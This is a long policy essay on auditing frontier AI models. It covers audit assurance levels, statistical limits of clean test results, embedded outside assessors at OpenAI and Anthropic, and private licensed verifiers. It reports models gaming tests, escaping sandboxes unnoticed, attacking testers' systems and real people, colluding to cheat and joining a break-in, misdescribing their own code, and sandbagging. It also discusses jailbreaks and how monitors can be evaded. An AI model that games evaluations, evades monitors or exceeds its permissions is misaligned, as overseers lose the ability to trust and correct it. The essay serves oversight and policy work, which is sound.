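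The auditors then test the model with its safeguards on and off and repeat some of the developer's 40 tests, while colleagues read the release checklist, the decision records and the log of concerns that staff raised. They notice that six of the 40 passes came from an earlier version of the model. In interviews, an engineer says the team thought the later changes were too small to matter, and a member of the safety team says nobody told them about the changes. Neither the model tests nor the checklist alone would have revealed the problem.

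The developer sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. The auditors record the developer's objections and their own replies, and an arbitrator settles any remaining dispute. The developer then reruns the six tests on the released version and revises its process so that any late change alerts the safety team. The auditors check both fixes. Companies can fix problems before publication, so published audits will tend to sound favourable. A reader should therefore look for a record of what the auditors originally found.

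The final report states the scope, anything left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and the recommendations. The company's board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary, with a statement from the auditors that it is fair.

An audit's conclusions hold only while the conditions they were based on last. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and doing a new review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the live system for changes. A conclusion would lapse automatically after a material change, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

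### What a clean test proves

Suppose the auditors in the example run 300 trials of their own and the model never takes an unauthorised action. Let p be the true probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

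With 300 trials the bound is 1%, so a result with no failures is compatible with up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditors would need three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 57 years if run one after another, or three weeks if split among a thousand copies of the model. Running them is expensive but possible. Checking three million results is harder, and making the trials resemble real use is harder still.

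The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail for AI. Testers commonly write many variations on a few scenarios. If the 300 trials came from 30 scenarios, and the model behaved the same way in every version of a scenario, the auditors would have only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. If their detection method missed half the failures, the bound for 300 independent trials would double to 2%.

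Cheating in tests can be hard to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built an automated monitor to catch models cheating in its tests, but treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss cases. In one known case, staff had accidentally set a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

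Trials also have to be representative of real attacks, and attackers keep trying until something works rather than choosing requests at random. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules, known as a "universal jailbreak", had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is an improvement, but a team that stopped after an hour would probably have reported finding none in the newer model.

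*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why test results may be a poor guide to real behaviour: tests leave situations out, they differ from ordinary use, and models sometimes work out that they are being tested. The paper proposes taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and using them to simulate how people would use the new one. This should make trials more representative of everyday use, but a sample of past conversations may contain few examples of rare disasters or new kinds of attack.

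The 3/n bound can be too high as well as too low. If auditors choose trials that are much harder than everyday use, the true failure rate may be well below 3/n.

### Models that behave differently under test

An AI developer could give auditors a more cautious version of its model than customers get. The check at AAL-2 that the two versions match is meant to catch this. Volkswagen deceived emissions inspectors in a similar way, by selling diesel cars with software that recognised a test and reduced pollution mainly while it lasted.

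A model can also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, even if no one at the company intended this. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test.

Such mentions became much more common within about a year. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rise from 1–2% in one Anthropic model to 20.6% in experimental models. The laboratory Neo Research found that the rate in Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly that of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models.

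The trend is not uniform. Forkast reported in July 2026 that Apollo Research had found such mentions in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. But a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so the newer model was not necessarily less aware of being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that by March 2026 awareness had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Hobbhahn described experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. A clean result from an aware model may therefore overstate how well the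 model behaves when it is unaware.

OpenAI's researchers found the opposite error, in which models do worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings, and found this gap in all six. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved its score substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

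This may help explain a result that at first seems to conflict with theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested only one such line. The experiment also shows how easily a human checker can make mistakes. Peralice at first thought that the automated graders had marked honest runs as cheating, then realised that the model had misdescribed its own code.

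Auditors therefore cannot correct for awareness by taking a fixed amount off every score, since its effect can go either way.

### Reading the model's reasoning

One remedy is to read what the model writes while it works. If an agent writes that it will behave well because someone is watching, an auditor can discount the test result. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended the method in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* but called it "a fragile capability" that developers could easily lose. In March, OpenAI still judged that its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

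In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) asked how long this would last. They drew on 25 expert interviews, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and described how oversight was likely to weaken without effective intervention.

By December some of this had happened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

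The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Auditors learn less from reading a model's written reasoning when the model can do more without writing it down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts.

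In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures measure what the models can do when asked. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it still refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

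AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model does this in nearly every run, an auditor has few runs that show how it behaves when it has not considered this. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

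Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those controls make the tests safer but may also make them easier for a model to recognise.

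### What auditors cannot yet do

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best in January 2026, and AAL-4 infeasible. Their paper identifies several missing abilities:

- Auditors cannot be sure that they have seen everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.
- They cannot reliably establish what a company has used its chips for. Researchers are working on "proof of training", technical evidence that a particular computation produced a particular model.
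- They cannot test a full-sized frontier model while both sides keep their secrets. Software called PySyft has made this possible in trials with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small models outside commercial use.
- They cannot dependably detect from outside that a company has changed its system. Some methods may reveal altered weights, but there has been little research on detecting new filters or instructions.
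- They cannot yet make wide use of zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way for a company to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. These need too much computing power.

Some substitutes are simple. Companies could reward whistleblowers, or vet a few auditors thoroughly and show each a different part of the secret material. They could also accept embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. American regulators already use a similar arrangement at large banks and nuclear plants.

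The authors also thought that it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. The later AISI results show that some of the abilities such scheming would require have improved, but not that models now scheme in this way of their own accord. In December 2025 AISI had found that models could sandbag when told to, but had found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

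### Objections to the proposal

Even a perfect audit needs standards to check the developer against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules contain few substantive ones. Most rules require a developer to have a safety policy but don't settle how strict it must be. In the worked example, the auditors could confirm that the developer ran all 40 tests and still have no agreed basis for deciding whether 40 was enough. Giving them deeper access would not solve this problem. Hadfield and Clark made the same complaint about management-system standards.

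The proposal is also limited mainly to models whose weights the developer keeps private, and it largely assumes a Western setting. It singles out China as a country that produces many frontier systems but has little outside assessment. If only cautious companies take part, they pay for the audits while the public stays exposed to risks from the others.

People may also read too much into the word "audited". Financial auditors have long had this problem, which they call the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about assessments that protect companies more than people applies here too. Printing the assurance level on every report should help, as long as readers know what AAL-1 leaves out.

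The evidence from 2026 is a particular problem for AAL-1, the recommended minimum for everyone, because this level depends heavily on watching how a model behaves in tests and reading what it writes. Both have become less reliable. If an AAL-1 audit finds that a model can help with a cyberattack, that finding still stands, because the model has demonstrated the ability, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it was when the recommendation was made. AAL-2 auditors can also look inside the model and compare the tests with the company's records, which gives the leading developers a stronger reason to pay for the more expensive audit.

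## What outside assessors have been allowed to see and publish

Until 2026, most outside testers saw a frontier model only shortly before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the near-final one. These testers included METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers.

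Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The dates support this. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, eleven days before the week of the attack. That model accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity, and most of the rest came from a model OpenAI used internally.

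Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders see more, on three quite different sets of terms.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. The plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. Even six days falls well short of an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

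The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason given in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had been using such message boards since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not establish whether the week they described in detail was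 typical.

They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw reasoning, and METR (2026) also lists more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Three people working for six days could have spent less than seven minutes on each transcript, even if they had done nothing else, so they relied on AI models for much of the reading. OpenAI supplied the API credits for this, which METR estimated were worth about $400,000 at list prices. METR took no payment. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost about as much as these credits, so few non-profits could easily have paid for this inquiry themselves.

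One drawback of the credits was that the investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. In at least one case, an AI analyst played down an agent's plainly malicious act, though METR found no specific evidence that the analyst did so on purpose. The investigators could not query the internal model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

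OpenAI had the right to redact the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that they noted any redaction important to their conclusions. OpenAI then published its own account, which drew partly on their work. They did not see that account beforehand or check its claims, so their involvement is no reason to trust it more.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic said it was granting this access because it cannot publish all its safety information, some of which would help competitors or criminals, but can show it to outsiders who then report their conclusions.

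The terms are generous by industry standards. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

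Three weeks later METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had begun this work in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. It again took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model usage.

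METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a far broader right than the one it announced in October. Anthropic used this right to remove more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did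 not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic in November to explain the redactions. Pip White, head of the company's UK and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

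METR's access did bring one discrepancy into the open. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The number matters because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already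 crossed the threshold, a case that no one could have made as well from the public version alone.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly pledged employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

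Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a score. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

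Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because an internal model did most of the damage in July. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it would report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but it could not tell the public.

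Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that models do not do so even under hard tests, that they have not done so in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

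Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer admitted in an interview that late changes had gone untested, as in the hypothetical audit described earlier, Apollo would have to prove this from records or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

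METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and can set its own priorities for that work. It also has a preliminary agreement for a second test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring agents. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to inform OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which may be useful but is hardly an outside check.

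| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | OpenAI's pilots, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Two METR staff and one contractor | Six METR staff | Apollo (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages, mostly from one week | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Selected models, training records and tests, which differ by assessor |
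| How long | Six days | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Who pays | METR took no payment; OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of credits | METR took no payment for its November report; Anthropic supplied model usage | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Company's control over publication | Redaction | Redaction in narrow categories, with no veto (any non-public information for the November report) | Redaction and requests for delay; no Transluce results on internal-only models |
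| What came out | A public report on the agents' behaviour | A report on research speed, with most of the key evidence removed | Apollo plans two reports and Transluce one |

All three arrangements let the assessor tell readers about redactions that affected its conclusions. This is an improvement on METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. Readers can now see roughly where information is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's account of what was redacted.

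### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models under voluntary agreements. Their access can be extensive. AISI, for example, ran sandbox tests of an unreleased Claude Mythos 5.2.

Government testers have some advantages that METR and Apollo lack, the most important of which is access to classified information. A private evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is a harmless error or a real leak, because that depends partly on classified facts. Anthropic went to the US National Nuclear Security Administration for help with this problem. A government institute can also compare a model's abilities with intelligence about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. If it finds that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it can warn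 the grid's operators and the security services without publishing anything. And because taxpayers fund it, it can keep its expert staff when a company refuses to cooperate.

This testing has led to repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

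But AISI has no legal power to demand a model or hold back its release, and CAISI's agreements leave that decision with the companies too. White's letter illustrates this, since Anthropic used it both to praise its work with AISI and to refuse Parliament the METR evidence. Government testers also answer to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in the country or want to use the models themselves, so public funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest.

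### What bank examiners can do

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the resident examiners whom American regulators place in the largest banks, as Amodei had in September. The comparison is accurate about where the assessors work, but much less accurate about what they can do when they find a problem.

By law, federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A bank that shows its supervisor legally privileged documents keeps the right to withhold them from everyone else, whereas a company that shows such documents to a private assessor may lose that right. If examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, impose fines and remove executives. In extreme cases the authorities can close the bank or end its deposit insurance.

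With powers like these, the investigators at OpenAI could have examined events as far back as May, followed the breach past 13 July and judged the company's safeguards for themselves. Their agency could have made OpenAI fix whatever they found. Instead, OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and decided whether they could return.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Bank examiners face legal limits on borrowing from the banks they examine, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job there. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include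 disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, so the companies have copied some of the banking rules, but as contract terms rather than law.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the complaint. If a company ended METR's access after promising that it could publish freely, the company would attract a lot of attention, and METR could explain what had happened. This gives METR some leverage, but probably not enough to make a company disclose a fact if it would rather accept the embarrassment.

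The AI assessors have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can make some of their concerns public. Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. Depositors usually learn of an examiner's worries only after something has gone wrong. METR, by contrast, could tell the public within weeks that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold.

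Legal powers also do little good if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

### Effects on release decisions

None of the three private arrangements is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a model's release. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. Cotra links this to the series of incidents that summer and does not credit any assessor's finding.

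Outside assessments have had their clearest effects so far on security. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October METR and Redwood reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company can usually fix such flaws without changing its plans for a model, so it has little reason to resist the findings.

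Releases have been harder to influence, partly because of timing. METR's view that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed the early-warning threshold appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The company may have heard it sooner, but the public could not have used it to press for a delay.

The lack of standards that Brundage and colleagues complained of is another problem. Cotra, who helped to investigate OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. An assessor may therefore be seriously worried but have no failed test to cite. Apollo's pilot tries to avoid this by starting from four definite claims. If Apollo showed that one of them was false, OpenAI would find that hard to dismiss.

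OpenAI would still decide what to do next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The assessors' presence could have effects that nobody records, for example if managers drop a plan because they would not want to explain it to METR. Apollo might hear of such a case but be unable to report it because of OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff.

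## Private verifiers licensed by government

METR and Apollo Research can work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission. In the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose, companies would have to use a private verifier licensed by the government. California has since borrowed the idea of state-approved private verifiers but does not require companies to use one.

### How a regulatory market works

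*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out the model in detail. Clark and Hadfield first released the paper in December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Their 2026 article keeps the core of the model.

The government first chooses an outcome but does not prescribe how to reach it. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public's confidence in road safety. Companies and non-profits that want to act as regulators then apply for a licence and must show that their methods produce the outcome. In an example from Hadfield and Clark, a firm that wanted to regulate the use of AI in hiring would have to show that its methods prevent discrimination as the government defines it.

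Every company in the market must then buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch to another. The contract, together with powers granted by the government, lets the regulator set requirements, demand data, carry out audits and impose fines.

Private regulators compete on price and convenience but are not supposed to compete on safety, because to keep its licence each must achieve the outcome the government sets. A regulator that worked out how to sample a bank's transactions automatically, for example, could charge less than one that sent inspectors. Clark and Hadfield hope the prospect of profit will attract money and engineers to invent such methods, work that public agencies can rarely afford. They suggest that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could leave to become a start-up selling regulation to AI companies.

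The government checks each regulator's results. It might compare the accident rates of the cars that each one oversees, and suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly. Clark and Hadfield think this would be easier than regulating the companies directly, since officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that cheat.

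In return, each company would answer to one regulator of its choice, because the law that created the market would probably have to override other regulatory requirements in the same area. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, and governments could agree to recognise each other's licences.

### Attacks on commercial drones

Clark and Hadfield illustrate this approach with commercial drones, which use AI to interpret what their cameras see. An attacker can fool this kind of AI by making tiny changes to an image. In one case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with nearly 100% confidence. A similar attack on a delivery drone might make it misjudge where it can safely land.

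The overseer could be the federal aviation regulator or a city. Suppose Los Angeles decides that no more than one in 1,000 attempted attacks may succeed. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Two regulators apply for licences. The first makes its clients train their models on large numbers of altered images, which is expensive and can make the drones worse at their ordinary work. The second has developed a cheaper way of training. Each keeps a secret collection of attack types for testing models before they fly. Both do well in the city's trials and receive licences, and San Francisco decides to accept those licences instead of running its own trials. Most drone companies choose the second regulator because it costs them less.

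A year later, Los Angeles hires its own attackers, who make 10,000 attempts on each regulator's clients. The limit is one success per 1,000 attempts, or ten in total for each regulator. Six attacks succeed against the first regulator's clients and 40 against the second's. The city suspends the second regulator's licence, and its clients have to move to another regulator. To make moving easier, the suspended regulator must hand over its clients' test sets and results. It can improve its method and apply again.

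Drones suit this regulatory model unusually well, because officials can stage an attack, see whether it works and repeat it thousands of times. They cannot test for catastrophes this way. If the required outcome were that no AI system should help anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack, every regulator would have a perfect record until the first disaster. Until then, the government would have to judge regulators by their methods, which takes the technical skill it was hoping to get from the private sector.

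Private regulators of frontier AI also have few customers to compete for. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. A regulator has little reason to keep improving unless it has several clients and could realistically lose some of them.

### Whether governments can control private regulators

The threat to revoke a verifier's licence has to be believable. American financial regulators approved a few credit-rating agencies and then wrote their ratings into so many rules that withdrawing approval became very difficult. Something similar could happen in AI if one verifier checked most of the leading developers and no other verifier had the staff to take over.

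Governments also need enough staff to supervise private verifiers. The US aviation regulator lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking. In 2015, government investigators found that one of the regulator's inspectors, who was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Clark and Hadfield blame this kind of weak oversight for the faulty flight software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They propose using independent regulators instead of manufacturers' employees, but accept that these regulators would need proper supervision too.

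The closest existing case is the market for legal services in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a government-appointed board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers. There were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. These bodies hardly compete, because each regulates a particular profession, and a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have to retrain, for example as a barrister. The reform led to new kinds of legal business, which won about a third of the market within six years, but it produced little innovation in regulation itself, and most of the bodies kept regulating much as they had before.

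A scheme for medical devices has gone more smoothly. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by an approved private firm, and officials observe some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The governments write the standards, so the scheme shows that they can share private auditors, but it does not test whether private regulators invent better methods. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to tell whether the scheme made devices safer.

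### From compulsion to reward

To create a full regulatory market, a legislature would have to impose a new duty on a powerful industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House that year, proposed a bargain that companies would find easier to accept. The government would still license private bodies to set standards and audit developers, but joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

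Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar exchange in which the verifiers are called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it sponsored California's bill SB 813. In a letter to legislators, Fathom argued that IVOs could revise their standards as the technology changed, and that verified companies would have an advantage over their competitors. It hoped that California's scheme would become a national standard in practice, since Congress had not set one.

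Clark and Hadfield would require a careless developer to buy oversight. Ball's and Fathom's versions are voluntary, so that developer can stay out and accept the risk of being sued. The reward for joining a voluntary scheme therefore has to be large enough to attract companies that would not otherwise join.

A certificate's value to a developer depends on how much the developer stands to lose and how far the certificate reduces that risk. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, which is an expected cost of $20 million a year. A certificate that removed this risk completely would be worth up to $20 million a year, so the developer would pay the $1 million or more that an AAL-2 audit costs. If the certificate only cut the chance of losing to 3.9%, it would be worth $500,000 a year, and a developer that cared only about money would not pay for the audit.

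The reward protects companies from liability by preventing some injured people from winning claims against them. Stronger protection attracts more companies but leaves more victims without compensation.

### What a certificate does in court

Suppose the hospital's AI agent leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, a doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient suffers lasting harm. To win a negligence claim against the agent's developer, the patient has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The patient's lawyers might look for evidence that the developer had tested the agent too little or had ignored complaints about missing allergies.

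A safe harbour makes the claim against the developer harder to win. In its strongest form, it gives the developer an affirmative defence. The developer wins, even if it was careless, by proving that the agent held a valid certificate on the day of the injury.

A weaker form is a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The court assumes that a certified developer was careful unless the patient produces evidence that it was not, such as an internal email about the missing allergies. The effect depends on how much evidence is enough. Someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that any credible evidence can overcome changes little, although it may end some weak cases early. A presumption that only "clear and convincing" evidence could overcome, a stricter test than civil courts normally apply, would block many more claims.

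### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. A month later its author, Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for AI. Press accounts of what followed conflict, but CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's successive versions, votes and committee analyses.

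Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). An MRO's certification of an AI product would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

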